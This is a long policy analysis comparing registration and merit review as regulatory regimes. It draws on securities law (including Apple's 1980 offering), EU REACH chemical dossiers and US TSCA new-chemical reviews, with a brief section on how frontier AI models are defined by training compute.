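# Formalities-only registration versus merit review for powerful AI models

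## What registration checks and what merit review checks

Registration and merit review are two ways for a government to control products that may do harm. Under registration, the maker files a record with a public authority, which checks that the record is complete and enters it in a register without judging the product. Under merit review, the authority examines the product against a standard such as safety, novelty or fairness, and the maker may not sell it without approval. Governments have long used one or the other for company shares, inventions, chemicals, pesticides and medical devices. Since 2023, legislators and researchers have proposed both for the most powerful AI models.

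In the United States, a share offering can face both registration and merit review. Apple Computer's did when the company first sold stock to the public on 12 December 1980. It offered 4.6 million shares at $22, which sold out in minutes, according to the Computer History Museum's *What Happened on December 12th*. Apple had registered the offering with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator, which checks whether a company has disclosed what investors need to know. Massachusetts regulators assessed the risk of the investment itself and barred the sale in their state. They thought the offering "too risky", according to a Wall Street Journal item from that morning, reprinted in Dr. Macenstein's *December 12th, 1980- Mass. says Apple's stock too risky to sell* (2006).

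R Street's *If we had it to do over again, we would have barred Genentech*, a commentary from an advocacy group opposed to such rules, reproduces part of a longer Journal article from the same day. The article reported that Apple's stock failed to meet several state provisions against fashionable companies without solid earnings. It is unclear which provisions those were, but course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare attribute the refusal to the price, which would fit the practice of the time. The Wisconsin Commissioner of Securities, for example, required a fair offering price and singled out common stock priced above 25 times the company's earnings per share. Apple registered in 27 states but did not try in Wisconsin, Illinois, Texas, Michigan, Alabama or Oklahoma, all known for strict regulators. Ohio allowed the offering only after close scrutiny.

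The shares ended their first day at $28.75 (Cole, 1980, *An 'Orderly' Debut For Apple*), and Apple went on to become one of the most valuable companies in the world. Opponents of merit review have cited the case ever since, but it is weaker evidence than they suggest. If Massachusetts compared the price with past earnings, a stock could fail that test and still do well. One refusal also doesn't show how many worthless offerings the same rules kept out. The refusal still had a real cost, and so did Apple's decision to avoid six states, because strict review also deters applicants whom a count of refusals leaves out.

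### Disclosure and merit review in securities law

Kansas passed the first modern state law on securities offerings in 1911, and other states followed with their own "blue sky" laws. After the crash of 1929, Congress took up the subject, and the original draft of the Securities Act of 1933 contained merit tests. Legislators deleted them and settled on full disclosure, according to *A Brief History of Securities Regulation* by the Wisconsin Department of Financial Institutions. The states kept their own laws, so a public offering usually had to satisfy both federal and state law. The SEC (1997) reported to Congress that about 40 states applied merit review, while a minority, like the SEC, required only disclosure.

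At the federal level, a company files a registration statement, which generally includes a prospectus and audited accounts. SEC staff decide whether to review it, using criteria they do not publish. If they review it, they generally send comments within 30 days, and the company responds by amending the statement. Sales may begin once the statement takes effect, typically by SEC order. Staff can object that a description is inadequate, so their review goes beyond a completeness check, which tests only whether every required field and document is present. But they do not judge whether the terms are good for investors. A company may sell shares on very poor terms if it describes them honestly, though federal law forbids it to present registration as SEC approval.

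Merit states also judged the terms of the offering. Typical rules in the SEC's 1997 list required insiders to repay loans from the company before the offering, and a company selling debt to show enough cash flow in the past year to service it. If the promoters of a young company had bought their shares for less than 85 percent of the offering price, the company had to place those shares in escrow or lower the price. A company can satisfy many such rules by changing its offer, so merit review changes products as well as stopping them. A regulator who was still dissatisfied could block the sale.

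Congress cut back this power in 1996 by exempting "covered securities", including exchange-listed shares, from state registration and review. Many states had already exempted listed shares under a model law of 1956. NASAA (2026), the association of state securities regulators, attributes that exemption to the exchanges' own listing conditions, such as independent directors and limits on deals with insiders. Federal disclosure review has therefore never been the only safeguard for listed shares, because the exchange, a private body, also judges the company. Apple's stock traded over the counter in 1980, not on an exchange.

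The dispute continues. In May the SEC (2026) proposed to end state registration for every offering registered with it. The change would mainly affect unlisted funds that hold property or business loans. NASAA objects that some states can refuse a debt offering when the issuer is unlikely to repay, while the SEC has no authority to block a sale for having unfair terms. The SEC concedes that state merit review may sometimes protect investors in ways its own review does not.

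NASAA's evidence on results is weaker than its legal argument. It cites a study of 140 unlisted property funds that trailed listed ones by at least $59.2 billion, mainly because of large upfront fees and conflicts of interest. Yet funds of this kind must clear merit review in at least 34 states, according to Nicholson's *SEC Proposes Federal Preemption of State Merit Review for Nontraded REITs and BDCs*. If the funds in the study also went through merit review, it did not prevent the losses, and the power to refuse a bad product helps only when the review's tests can identify one.

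### Three questions and a scale

Regimes of any kind fall on a rough scale from a bare notice to a full licence. Where a regime falls depends on what the authority checks, what it means if the authority does not respond, and what legal status the applicant holds at the end.

| Regime | What the authority checks | What silence means | Legal status that follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notification | Nothing in advance | Nothing, since the activity needs no consent | The applicant has met a duty to report |
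| Registration | Whether the filing is complete | The applicant waits for an entry that a complete filing earns | An entry in the record and a right to proceed |
| Registration with a standstill period | Completeness, and more if the authority chooses | Consent, once the period ends | A right to proceed, with no finding about the product |
| Affirmative determination | Whether the product meets a standard | The applicant may not proceed | Permission that rests on a finding |
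| Full licence | The product, and often the maker and its premises | The applicant may not proceed | Permission with continuing conditions, which the authority can withdraw |

Securities law has examples of the lighter regimes. An example of notification is the short notice that companies selling shares under certain federal exemptions send the SEC within 15 days *after* the first sale. Some state exemptions instead require companies to file before the offer and then wait five to ten days. This is a standstill period, a fixed time after filing during which the applicant may not go ahead. A regime has default clearance if the applicant may then proceed unless the authority has objected.

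*AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024), a study of four ways to regulate AI, gives better examples of plain registration and full licensing. Anyone who agrees to act as an agent of a foreign principal in the United States must register with the Department of Justice within ten days, and may not begin the work before registering. To get the licence it needs to sell a vaccine, a company must submit its laboratory and clinical studies and draft labels to the Food and Drug Administration, wait for an extensive review, and in some cases let inspectors into its plant.

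Real regimes do not always fit one row. Under the Securities Act, a registration statement takes effect automatically 20 days after filing unless the SEC steps in, which is default clearance. But companies normally file an amendment that delays this until the SEC acts. In practice, they must therefore wait for the SEC as they would under an affirmative determination, although it checks only disclosure. An authority with the power to examine the product itself can also lose its chance to object when a deadline passes. The effect of a missed deadline matters most when staff are short, because products go through unexamined if no response counts as clearance, and applicants queue if it does not.

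The economist Milton Friedman (1962), in *Capitalism and Freedom*, draws a simpler distinction for occupations, between registration, certification and licensing. Under registration, people who do a certain kind of work must list their names in an official register, and the state cannot turn away anyone willing to be listed. Under certification, an agency attests that a person has certain skills, but people without the certificate may still practise. In most American states at the time, anyone could work as an accountant, but only those who had passed a test could use the title "certified public accountant". Under licensing, a person must show competence or pass some test before working, and anyone who practises without a licence faces a fine or jail.

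Certification has no row in the table because it forbids nothing. A government can use it to judge quality without controlling entry, by testing products and publishing the results while untested ones stay on sale. Friedman warned that certification often turns into licensing, as states reserve more and more work for certificate holders. He distrusted licensing because the demand for it usually came from the occupation itself, whose members then ran the licensing boards and could keep competitors out. He saw a limited case for registration, which might help the police find out who had access to firearms or help the state collect a tax. In both cases the register is useful because another official acts on it. Friedman was more doubtful about using registration to protect consumers from fraud in advance.

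### When "registration" means merit review

Statutes use these terms differently from Friedman. Guha and colleagues warn that regulators do not clearly distinguish registration from licensing, and that some "registration" regimes work like licences. They give the example of pesticides, which cannot be sold in the United States unless the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has registered them. According to Bergeson & Campbell's *The Federal Insecticide, Fungicide, and Rodenticide Act Frequently Asked Questions*, a law firm's guide, the EPA must first find that the product's composition supports the maker's claims, that its label complies with the law, and that it will work without unreasonable harm to people or the environment. To decide what harm is unreasonable, the EPA weighs the costs of using the pesticide against its benefits, but it does not consider benefits when deciding whether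 residues on food are safe. This is merit review by affirmative determination on all three questions, because the EPA must judge the product before the maker may sell it.

State securities law uses the word "registration" even more broadly. The model law of 1956, which 41 states had adopted in whole or in large part by 1997, offers three methods. "Registration by notification" requires only a notice and is generally for mature companies with sound earnings. "Registration by coordination" runs alongside the SEC's review. "Registration by qualification" requires a full review by the state. Shares can be called registered after any of the three, so a buyer who knows only that they are registered can't tell whether an official examined the offer.

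### Frontier models and training compute

Any regime for AI must also define which models it covers. Some proposals cover AI systems used in sensitive fields such as law enforcement. Others cover frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, whatever their use. Advocates of the second approach would like to select models by how dangerous they are, but Guha and colleagues point out that researchers have no agreed measure of catastrophic risk. A model's abilities can also grow after release, when users train it further, find better ways to instruct it or connect it to other software. Lawmakers therefore look for a substitute they can measure. One proposal used test scores, such as 1300 on the SAT, the American college admission test. Laws usually use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train the model, with a threshold such as 10^26 operations.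 A developer can estimate this number before training begins from its chips and planned training time, and models trained with more compute have generally been more capable. But better methods can produce similar abilities in smaller models, so a fixed threshold may miss models that lawmakers would have wanted to cover.

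## How the EU registers chemicals after a completeness check

European chemicals law also uses a measurable quantity, tonnage, as a proxy for danger. Under REACH, the European Union's main regulation on chemicals, a company must register each substance it makes or imports in amounts above one tonne a year by filing safety data with the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA). Article 5 of the regulation, headed "No data, no market", forbids companies to make or sell an unregistered substance in the EU. But no official has to find the substance safe before sales begin.

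A group of manufacturers, importers and their representatives registered dimethyl ether, a propellant gas in spray cans, on 30 November 2010, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Nouryon Performance Formulations v Commission* (2025). The registration covered quantities of 1,000 tonnes or more a year per company. Akzo Nobel Industrial Chemicals, later renamed Nouryon, led the filing. REACH allows only one registration per substance, so companies normally file jointly and share the cost of the data.

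The dossier grows with the tonnage. From one tonne, it covers basic properties and simple tests, such as whether the substance causes mutations in bacteria. From 10 tonnes, the company generally adds a 28-day toxicity study in animals and its own assessment of how people can use the substance safely. From 100 tonnes, the standard requirements include a 90-day study and a study of harm to unborn animals. From 1,000 tonnes, they also include a study of harm to unborn animals in a second species and a longer study of effects on reproduction.

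A company can leave out a test if it gives a reason that REACH permits, or it can submit other evidence, often test results for a similar chemical. The EU allows these exceptions partly to reduce animal testing. For the same reason, a company that lacks certain animal studies must propose them to ECHA and wait for its consent before doing them. A dossier can therefore be complete with a plan for a test, or an argument against doing one, instead of a result.

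### The completeness check and the registration number

Article 20 gives ECHA three weeks to confirm that the company has supplied every required element and paid the fee. ECHA had longer for chemicals already on the market if companies submitted the registration in the two months before a registration deadline. The check does not include "an assessment of the quality or the adequacy of any data" or of the company's reasons for omitting data. If something is missing, ECHA gives the company time to supply it and rejects the registration if the dossier remains incomplete.

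Once the dossier is complete, ECHA issues a registration number. Under Article 21, a company may start making or importing a new substance if three weeks pass without an objection from ECHA, which can object only that the dossier is incomplete. The registration number is therefore not evidence that the substance is safe, although a buyer could easily read it as approval.

At first, ECHA checked only that the relevant fields of a dossier were filled in. Fasey and Bolzonello (2020), in *Decisions of the Echa Board of Appeal*, trace the stricter check to a case in which the lead registrant for charcoal challenged ECHA's decision to accept another company's separate registration of the same substance. The Board of Appeal, of which Fasey was a member, held that besides searching the fields automatically for text, ECHA had to make sure that the information was meaningful and addressed the legal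 requirements.

ECHA then began to screen some new dossiers by hand and re-examined some old ones, to catch companies that had filled in the fields without answering the questions. As of 2020, the Board had not ruled on how much technical detail ECHA's staff could examine before a completeness check became a judgement of quality. Fasey and Bolzonello thought the law left room for closer scrutiny. The charcoal case suggests that even a completeness check needs some human judgement, since software that checks only whether a field contains text will accept nonsense.

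### What German authorities found in the dossiers

Two German authorities, the Federal Institute for Risk Assessment (BfR) and the Federal Environment Agency (Umweltbundesamt), have examined what companies submitted. In *REACH Compliance*, Springer, Herrmann and colleagues (2015) started with 1,932 dossiers for substances in the top tonnage band, as they stood in March 2014, and were able to assess 1,814. They did not single out suspicious dossiers, and they used a fixed series of questions to check eight subjects in each one, including genetic damage, harm to reproduction, breakdown in the environment and toxicity to wildlife.

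The reviewers found 58 percent of the dossiers non-compliant on at least one subject. They reached no firm conclusion on another 42 percent, usually because the company had replaced a standard test with other data or given a reason for omitting it. Only one dossier met the requirements on all eight subjects.

A dossier counted toward the 58 percent if it failed on just one of eight subjects, a rule that Springer and colleagues concede is very conservative. Most of the failing dossiers fell short on only one or two subjects. Genetic damage had the highest failure rate, at 28 percent, while the other subjects ranged from 3 to 15 percent. A gap in the data also doesn't show that a substance is harmful. However, some of the undecided dossiers probably had failures too, and the common faults were basic. Companies submitted tests of a material other than the registered substance, or studies that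 did not follow an accepted guideline.

Oertel, Maul and colleagues (2017) examined many of the substitutes and omissions that the first study of these dossiers had left undecided. Depending on the subject, 12 to 61 percent of the data sets lacked essential information or needed correction, and 19 to 56 percent were adequate. The rest remained unresolved. In a separate random sample, they compared the material tested in the most important studies with the registered substance. The two matched in 66 percent of the studies and differed in 28 percent. Some companies may have meant to use data on a similar chemical and failed to label it as such, but a check for filled fields would miss the mismatch either way.

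BfR presented the combined results at a workshop in August 2018. By then the project had assessed more than 3,800 dossiers, including some from the lower band of 100 to 1,000 tonnes. The Food Packaging Forum, a foundation that follows chemicals policy, reported that 32 percent of chemicals in the top band were non-compliant and 31 percent compliant. In the lower band, the figures were 19 and 44 percent. These are almost certainly shares of data entries, not chemicals, because only 19 percent of top-band dossiers had adequate data on the worst subject, so 31 percent could not have passed on every subject. Umweltbundesamt's *REACH Compliance* (2020) reported that, after closer examination, an average of 24 percent of entries in the lower band were non-compliant.

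A third of entries in the top band and a quarter in the lower one are less alarming figures than 58 percent of dossiers, but they are still poor. These are the chemicals Europe uses in the largest amounts, and the studies covered the properties that matter most for health and the environment.

### ECHA's compliance checks

ECHA can examine any dossier after registration to see whether it meets the legal requirements. This compliance check is the first time ECHA judges the quality of the data. ECHA's director of evaluation reported in BfR's *Data Availability in REACH Registrations* that, by the end of 2013, the agency had completed more than 1,000 checks of dossiers from the first registration deadline and found 69 percent non-compliant. In 2016, 168 of 183 new checks led to requests for more information, according to Citeline's *ECHA Report* (2017).

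Those failure rates do not represent all registrations, because ECHA looks for dossiers that are likely to have gaps, which is a sensible use of limited staff. The director said that most of the first 1,000 were not chosen at random. In 2025, ECHA's targets included companies that had left a joint registration to file alone. It inspected 13 of their dossiers and found almost all non-compliant, according to CIRS Group, a regulatory consultancy. The German studies are better evidence about the whole register, at least for high-tonnage substances.

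In 2025 ECHA checked nearly 1,200 dossiers for 196 substances and adopted 208 decisions on compliance. Over the five years from 2021, it examined more than 10,000 dossiers and issued 1,198 decisions requiring 6,693 further pieces of information, according to CIRS Group's summary of ECHA's latest five-year review. The share of dossiers that failed could be higher than the 12 percent these totals suggest, because a single check can cover a joint registration with many dossiers. In 2024, for example, 313 checks covered almost 2,000 registrations, according to Bergeson & Campbell.

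REACH originally required ECHA to check at least 5 percent of dossiers for compliance. In April 2020, *Commission Regulation (EU) 2020/507* raised the minimum to 20 percent. The regulation cites a BfR paper on data quality, so the German findings seem to have contributed to the change. By the end of 2024, ECHA had checked 23 percent of all registrations and 34 percent of those for 100 tonnes or more.

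### How long a correction takes

ECHA opened its check of dimethyl ether on 29 March 2016, more than five years after the registration. Within a month it sent the companies a draft decision asking them for two studies, one of harm to unborn rabbits and one of longer-term effects on reproduction. Both were standard requirements for the top tonnage band.

The companies and the member states' authorities can comment on a draft of this kind. If a member state proposes a change, ECHA refers the draft to a committee of the member states, which has 60 days to agree unanimously. If the committee fails to agree, as it did over dimethyl ether, the European Commission decides. In that case, the Commission ordered the studies on 16 October 2019 and gave the companies 36 months to deliver them, which put the deadline almost twelve years after the registration.

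The companies also challenged the order in court, but the EU's General Court dismissed their case in 2023. A company that had taken over the registration in 2021 appealed, and the Court of Justice dismissed the appeal in 2025 because that company had not been a party to the first case. The registration stayed in force throughout.

The dimethyl ether case probably took longer than most, because the member states disagreed and the companies sued. The Food Packaging Forum reported that in one year ECHA asked for more information in 211 of 286 checks. ECHA said that most companies then supplied data that met the requirements. But even a cooperative company may need years to complete a long animal study, and it can keep selling the substance in the meantime.

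ECHA has little power over a company that refuses to comply. It can revoke a registration in some situations, but current law does not let it do so just because the company has ignored a final decision on its data, according to Chemycal's *Revocation of the REACH Registration Decisions*, a summary of a paper by ECHA. National authorities are responsible for punishment. A company can also end a check by leaving the market. In one case, ECHA invalidated a registration because manufacture had stopped, and the same letter closed the pending evaluation. The company could still sell stock it had made or imported before the cut-off date. The "no data, no market" rule is therefore strict about whether a company has filed, but much weaker once the company has a registration number.

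### How registration data led to restrictions

Registration has had its best results where officials have used the data to control particular substances. ECHA screens the database for signs of hazard and demands missing tests. If the evidence is strong enough, authorities can give a substance a harmonised classification, an official hazard category that applies throughout the EU. They can also restrict it, by banning it or setting conditions on its use, or add it to a list of substances of very high concern. The Commission selects some substances from that list for authorisation, and companies may then use those only with its permission.

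Authorisation is merit review, and registration helps ECHA decide which substances need it. Officials therefore don't have to judge thousands of chemicals one by one before sale, but people may be exposed to a harmful substance for years before anyone acts.

In a 2021 review, ECHA reported that it had added 71 chemicals to the harmonised list over five years because they might cause cancer, mutations or harm to reproduction. The Food Packaging Forum says ECHA relied on information from companies. From 2021 to 2025, the EU added or revised classifications for 202 substances, including 63 in the most serious categories for those three effects. ECHA added 44 substances to the list of very high concern, bringing the total to 253, and recommended 19 for authorisation. It also received 14 proposals for restrictions, including one covering all PFAS, a family of long-lasting chemicals.

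It is hard to tell how many of these measures depended on registration. Regulators also use published research, and they restricted chemicals before REACH existed. Still, a register shows them who makes each substance and in what amounts, and it includes test results that companies might otherwise have kept private. It also gives ECHA a company to ask when a result is missing.

Poor-quality dossiers limit this benefit. Most substances recently added to the list of very high concern were listed because they harm reproduction, persist in the environment or build up in living things. Yet Springer and colleagues could confirm adequate data on reproduction in only 5 percent of dossiers, because companies so often replaced or omitted the required studies. In a summary of its latest review, reproduced by Certifico (2026), ECHA lists data quality and late updates as continuing problems. Later steps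 are also slow. Many substances still await full evaluation, and the campaign group HEJSupport complains in its response, *Progress in Chemicals Management Must Be Matched by Faster Action*, that many planned restrictions are delayed.

### The abandoned revision of REACH

The Commission announced a revision of REACH in October 2020, partly to improve the dossiers. By April 2025 it was proposing that registrations expire after ten years and that ECHA be able to revoke them, according to ChemLinked's *EU REACH Revision Faces Industry Backlash at CARACAL-54*. The proposal would also have let ECHA repeat the completeness check at any time, according to the consultancy H2 Compliance. In *Directions for the REACH revision* (2025), the environmental law group ClientEarth called that power "long overdue".

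At present a registration lasts indefinitely, so ECHA must find a bad dossier and pursue the company. Making registrations expire after ten years would instead have required companies to return to ECHA to stay on the market. The power to revoke registrations would have given ECHA a penalty that no company could treat as a routine expense.

Industry, led by the trade association Cefic, warned that costs for small and medium-sized companies would rise by 40 percent, according to Critical Catalyst's *Major Revision to EU REACH Regulation Impacts the Cosmetics Industry*. The estimate comes from the industry that would have paid these costs. It also appears to cover the whole package, including digital product passports and new methods of assessment, so it is little help in estimating the cost of expiry or revocation alone.

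The Commission's internal Regulatory Scrutiny Board rejected a first version of the proposal in September 2025. On 27 April 2026 the environment commissioner, Jessika Roswall, told members of the European Parliament that the Commission would not issue a proposal, according to National Law Review's *Commission Officially Sets Aside Plans for a Full Revision of REACH* (2026). She argued that companies needed legal certainty. The Food Packaging Forum reported that Cefic and the German industry association VCI supported the decision.

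The Commission now plans to simplify and update REACH through comitology, a procedure for adopting technical changes with committees of national officials. The Council of the European Union's *REACH Regulation* (2026), a background note for ministers, suggests that these changes could cover data requirements and safety data sheets, but does not mention expiry or revocation. The Commission has also promised stricter enforcement against imports. In a recent project, inspectors made 2,603 checks in 29 countries and found that one in three substances in imported mixtures lacked the required registration.

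## How US law handles new chemicals when the agency stays silent

Under REACH, a company must supply safety data before it can register a chemical. The US Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, which covers most chemicals other than pesticides, food, drugs and cosmetics, required much less. A company had to notify the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) of a new chemical and wait 90 days. If EPA did nothing in that time, the company could start production.

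Until 2016, a company could begin manufacturing a new chemical if EPA did not act on its notice in time. Congress then amended the Toxic Substances Control Act to require EPA to make a finding on every new chemical before anyone may manufacture it. Companies still file the same kind of notice with the same agency, so the Act offers a rare comparison between the two rules, although other things changed in the same years.

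### What companies filed

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, described the old system in *Chemical Regulation* (2005). In a premanufacture notice, a company identified the chemical, explained how it would make, use and dispose of it, and estimated how much it would produce and how far people and the environment would be exposed. The company had to submit any test data it had and describe other data it could reasonably find, but it did not have to test anything.

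Few companies tested voluntarily. EPA estimated that most notices contained no test data, and that only about 15 percent contained data on health or safety. Some tests took over a year or cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, and a notice without data could clear by default like any other. Once production began, a company could usually make more of the chemical than it had estimated, or sell it for other uses, without filing again, unless EPA had issued a special rule for that chemical.

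EPA staff filled gaps in toxicity data with models that predict a chemical's toxicity from tested chemicals of similar structure. EPA believed that its models were more likely to raise a false alarm than to miss a danger, but had only limited studies to support this. In a 2001 study of polymers, PPG Industries found the models highly accurate in predicting toxicity to rainbow trout but wrong in about a quarter of cases when predicting effects on algae growth.

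After this screening, EPA gave only about 20 percent of notices a detailed review. It dropped the others because the chemicals seemed to pose little risk. So when EPA stayed silent under the old law, it had often looked at the chemical briefly, usually without test results.

### Why EPA could rarely demand tests

EPA could restrict a new chemical until better data arrived only if it found that it lacked the information to judge the chemical. It also had to find either that the chemical *may* present an unreasonable risk, or that production and exposure would be substantial. If EPA found that a chemical *will* present an unreasonable risk, it had to act against it.

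EPA could also order tests of new and existing chemicals by regulation, but only after making similar findings about risk or exposure. It therefore often needed evidence of risk before it could demand the tests that would produce that evidence.

EPA could still act on some new chemicals without test data, because it had to show only that a chemical might be dangerous. Resemblance to a known toxic chemical could help it show this. From 1979 to June 2016, companies filed 40,151 premanufacture notices, according to EPA's *New Chemical Program Statistics Prior to June 22, 2016*. EPA issued 1,729 consent orders, which bind a company to restrictions or tests, and companies withdrew another 2,082 notices in the face of EPA action. EPA probably had the most difficulty with chemicals unlike any that scientists had tested, because the models used to predict toxicity had little to compare them with.

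### The 62,000 chemicals listed without review

Companies could keep making chemicals already on the market without filing a premanufacture notice. EPA's inventory included about 62,000 of these chemicals when the agency began its reviews in 1979. In 2005 they still made up about three quarters of the inventory, and EPA had required tests for fewer than 200 of them.

Restricting a listed chemical was even harder. EPA had to conclude that the chemical presented an unreasonable risk, consider the economic effects of a rule, and choose the least burdensome remedy that would work. In 1989 it tried to phase out most uses of asbestos, but a federal appeals court threw out the rule two years later for lack of "substantial evidence". GAO described the case in 2009 testimony to Congress, also titled *Chemical Regulation*, and counted only five existing chemicals that EPA had regulated under the Act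 since 1976.

The 2016 amendment also set deadlines for reviewing existing chemicals. EPA chose the first ten from its own list of priorities and found that all ten presented an unreasonable risk, according to GAO's *EPA Chemical Reviews* (2023). These ten are not a representative sample of the inventory, because EPA already had reason to worry about them, but they do show that being listed in the inventory was not evidence that a chemical was safe.

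### What the 2016 amendment requires

Under the Lautenberg amendment, EPA can make five findings about a new chemical. If EPA finds that the chemical is not likely to present an unreasonable risk, the company may proceed. The other four findings are that the chemical presents such a risk, that it may present one, that production and exposure will be substantial, or that EPA has too little information. Each of these four leads to an order or rule that restricts the chemical or keeps it off the market.

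EPA can now restrict a new chemical solely because information about it is insufficient, without also needing signs of danger or heavy exposure. The agency usually lets the company go ahead under conditions, which sometimes include running tests later.

EPA still has 90 days and can extend the period by up to 90 more. But if it misses the deadline, the company has to keep waiting.

### Review times, restrictions and filings

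The table uses GAO's figures and EPA's two sets of statistics. The later EPA set is *Statistics for the New Chemicals Program under TSCA* (TSCA is the Act's usual abbreviation). Years are fiscal years except in the row on review times.

| Measure | Before the amendment | After the amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Notices on which EPA made a formal finding | About 20% | 100% required |
| Reviews finished within 90 days | No published series | 0 to 14% a year, 2017 to May 2022 |
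| Outcome: restrictions by order | About 5%, 2013–2015 | 44%, June 2016 to April 2025 |
| Outcome: company withdrew | About 9%, in the face of EPA action, 2013–2015 | 21%, for any reason, June 2016 to April 2025 |
| Premanufacture notices filed per year | 568 to 659, 2010–2015 | 167 to 196, 2019–2024 |

Restrictions became far more common after the amendment. In the three years before it, consent orders and withdrawals equalled about 14 percent of notices filed. Afterwards, about two thirds of completed cases ended in restrictions, a block or a withdrawal. The true change is smaller than the difference between these figures, because the earlier count leaves out withdrawals for ordinary business reasons. In the three years before the amendment, EPA also issued 383 rules that required companies to file again before using a reviewed chemical in certain new ways. The table omits these rules,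 which are a lighter form of control.

Reviews also became slow. Each year from 2017 to 2022, between 53 and 90 percent of the reviews EPA completed took more than 180 days. In May 2022, EPA was still reviewing 10 percent of the notices it received in 2018.

EPA officials dispute that they missed the legal deadline in these cases, because a company can agree to suspend the 90-day clock and EPA obtained such agreements almost every time. But companies had little choice, since they can't start production without a finding from EPA, and EPA can respond to missing data with restrictions.

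The backlog has persisted. On 1 April 2025, EPA had 427 notices under review. For 136 of them, it was waiting for the company to send more information or sign an order. In *The TSCA Backlog* (2026), the American Chemistry Council, the chemical industry's main US trade association, counted 453 new chemicals under review on 28 May 2026. Of these, 416 were past 90 days and 307 had waited more than a year.

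### What else changed

The new requirement did not cause all of this delay. It took effect the day the president signed it, when several hundred chemicals were already at different stages of review, according to EPA's *Day 90 Report* (2016). The office that reviewed new chemicals also had to start reviewing existing ones under fixed deadlines.

EPA estimates that the duty to make a finding on every notice increased its workload about fivefold, but its staff hardly grew. The office had about 300 full-time posts in 2018 and 305 in fiscal 2022, against the 374 it said it needed. A reorganisation in 2020 moved about 15 percent of the new chemicals staff to work on existing chemicals. By June 2022, the new chemicals division had two human health assessors, the specialists who judge a chemical's danger to people. GAO partly blamed poor workforce planning, while EPA said the main problem was money.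 GAO's *New Chemicals Program* (2025) said that EPA still needed a systematic way to manage the programme and assess its performance.

Companies cause some of the delay. They often send information late or change their plans, and EPA then has to redo its assessment. EPA explains that an increase in planned production, for example, can raise the amount of a chemical likely to escape into the environment. From October 2024 to March 2025, 80 of the 258 risk assessments EPA completed were rework.

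EPA's record on microbes is the best evidence that requiring a finding need not cause a long wait. Companies must also notify EPA before they use certain new microorganisms commercially, and the same law requires a finding on each. From 2017 to 2021, EPA finished 73 to 97 percent of these reviews within 90 days, and it approved all but one of the microbes without restrictions. The microbes may have been easier to assess, and EPA decided no more than 40 cases a year. The contrast suggests that much of the delay for chemicals came from the number and difficulty of the cases and from a shortage of staff.

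The results also depended on who applied the law. Of the chemicals and microbes it decided on, EPA cleared 22 percent without restrictions in fiscal 2017, 77 percent in 2019 and 19 percent in 2023. Congress did not rewrite the standard in those years, so the swings probably reflect changes in EPA policy, along with some variation in what companies submitted. Requiring an affirmative determination makes officials reach a conclusion, but they can still be strict or lenient.

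### The industry's case on delay

Manufacturers argue that slow reviews discourage investment and drive new products abroad. In a survey of American Chemistry Council members, 70 percent of respondents said they had decided to introduce new chemicals outside the United States because of delays, uncertainty and other problems with EPA's reviews. According to Chemical Processing's *Improve EPA’s New Chemicals Program or Risk More Innovation Offshoring*, 80 percent said EPA took more than a year to review their chemical. The reported waiting times fit the official record, but the answers about moving abroad are weaker evidence because they come from companies campaigning for faster reviews and do not show how many products moved.

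The fall in filings is more persuasive. Companies now submit less than a third as many premanufacture notices as they did in the early 2010s. Applications for the faster route, which covers chemicals made in amounts up to 10,000 kilograms a year, have fallen too, so companies have not simply switched to it. But the sharpest yearly drop in premanufacture notices, from 371 to 178, came in fiscal 2019, just as EPA finalised a new fee schedule. Fees may therefore explain part of the decline, and some companies may have dropped chemicals they expected EPA to restrict.

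The industry also argues that new chemicals are typically safer than those they replace, so delay can prolong exposure to more dangerous products. The EPA official in charge of the programme agreed in 2022 that this was sometimes true. The argument is a serious objection to reviewing only new products strictly, since the 62,000 older chemicals entered the inventory without review. It would be stronger with figures on how often delayed chemicals were safer than the ones they would have replaced.

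### The health advocates' case on weak findings

Health and environmental groups reply that Congress wanted thorough reviews and that reviews should not be judged by their speed. An environmental health group told GAO that companies could shorten the process by sending complete information from the start.

The groups mainly object that EPA approves chemicals without knowing enough about them. In August 2026, CHIPS Communities United and the Sierra Club asked a federal appeals court to review consent orders for two chemicals used to make semiconductors. Earthjustice, an environmental law group, says EPA allowed immediate use even though it had identified possible risks of cancer, neurological harm and sudden death and lacked the information to calculate them. *NGOs Challenge EPA Approval of Two New Chemicals* (Bergeson, Engler and colleagues, 2026) reports that the companies must submit certain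 test results to continue production beyond set time limits. Workers could therefore be exposed before the results arrive. The law lets EPA approve a chemical on conditions while it waits for data, so the case may depend on whether these conditions protect people well enough.

EPA almost never refuses a chemical outright. From June 2016 to May 2022, it made about 1,200 findings on premanufacture notices. It banned none of the chemicals and held back 13 until the companies had tested them. In 2024 a federal appeals court overturned nine of EPA's ten orders blocking chemicals that fiscal year. These figures understate EPA's influence, because companies withdrew hundreds of notices during review and many other companies accepted restrictions.

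### Reform bills and the fee deadline

Republicans in both houses of Congress proposed changes in 2026. A House draft released in January would speed up approvals and narrow the health and environmental concerns that EPA could raise, according to Bloomberg Law's *Draft House Bill Floats Major Changes to Key US Chemicals Law* (2026). It would also prioritize chemicals with evidence of health or safety benefits and those needed for national security or critical supply chains.

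A Senate draft released in February focused on new chemicals and would have extended EPA's power to charge fees by 20 years, according to Bloomberg Law's *Senate Releases Draft Bill Overhauling EPA New Chemicals Program* (2026). Environmental groups called it "worse than we could have imagined" (Borst, *Senate Republicans release draft TSCA reform bill*, 2026). At a March hearing, Republicans and industry representatives criticized the current rules as burdensome, while Democrats warned that EPA lacked the staff to carry out any overhaul. In August, more than 30 scientists, health professionals and public health advocates urged the Senate not to weaken the Act, according to SEJ's *Scientists Warn Senate TSCA Overhaul Could Put Children At Greater Risk* (2026).

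Congress has not changed the standard for new chemicals. Its most urgent decision is about the fees, which pay for about a quarter of the new chemicals programme, according to Bergeson & Campbell's *Senate EPW Committee Examines Draft TSCA Fee Reauthorization and Improvement Act*. EPA's authority to charge them was due to expire on 30 September 2026. Bergeson and Hutton (2026) explain in *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA's TSCA Fee Authority* that a temporary spending law extended it only to 11 December, and that Congress postponed the amendments as the midterm elections approached.

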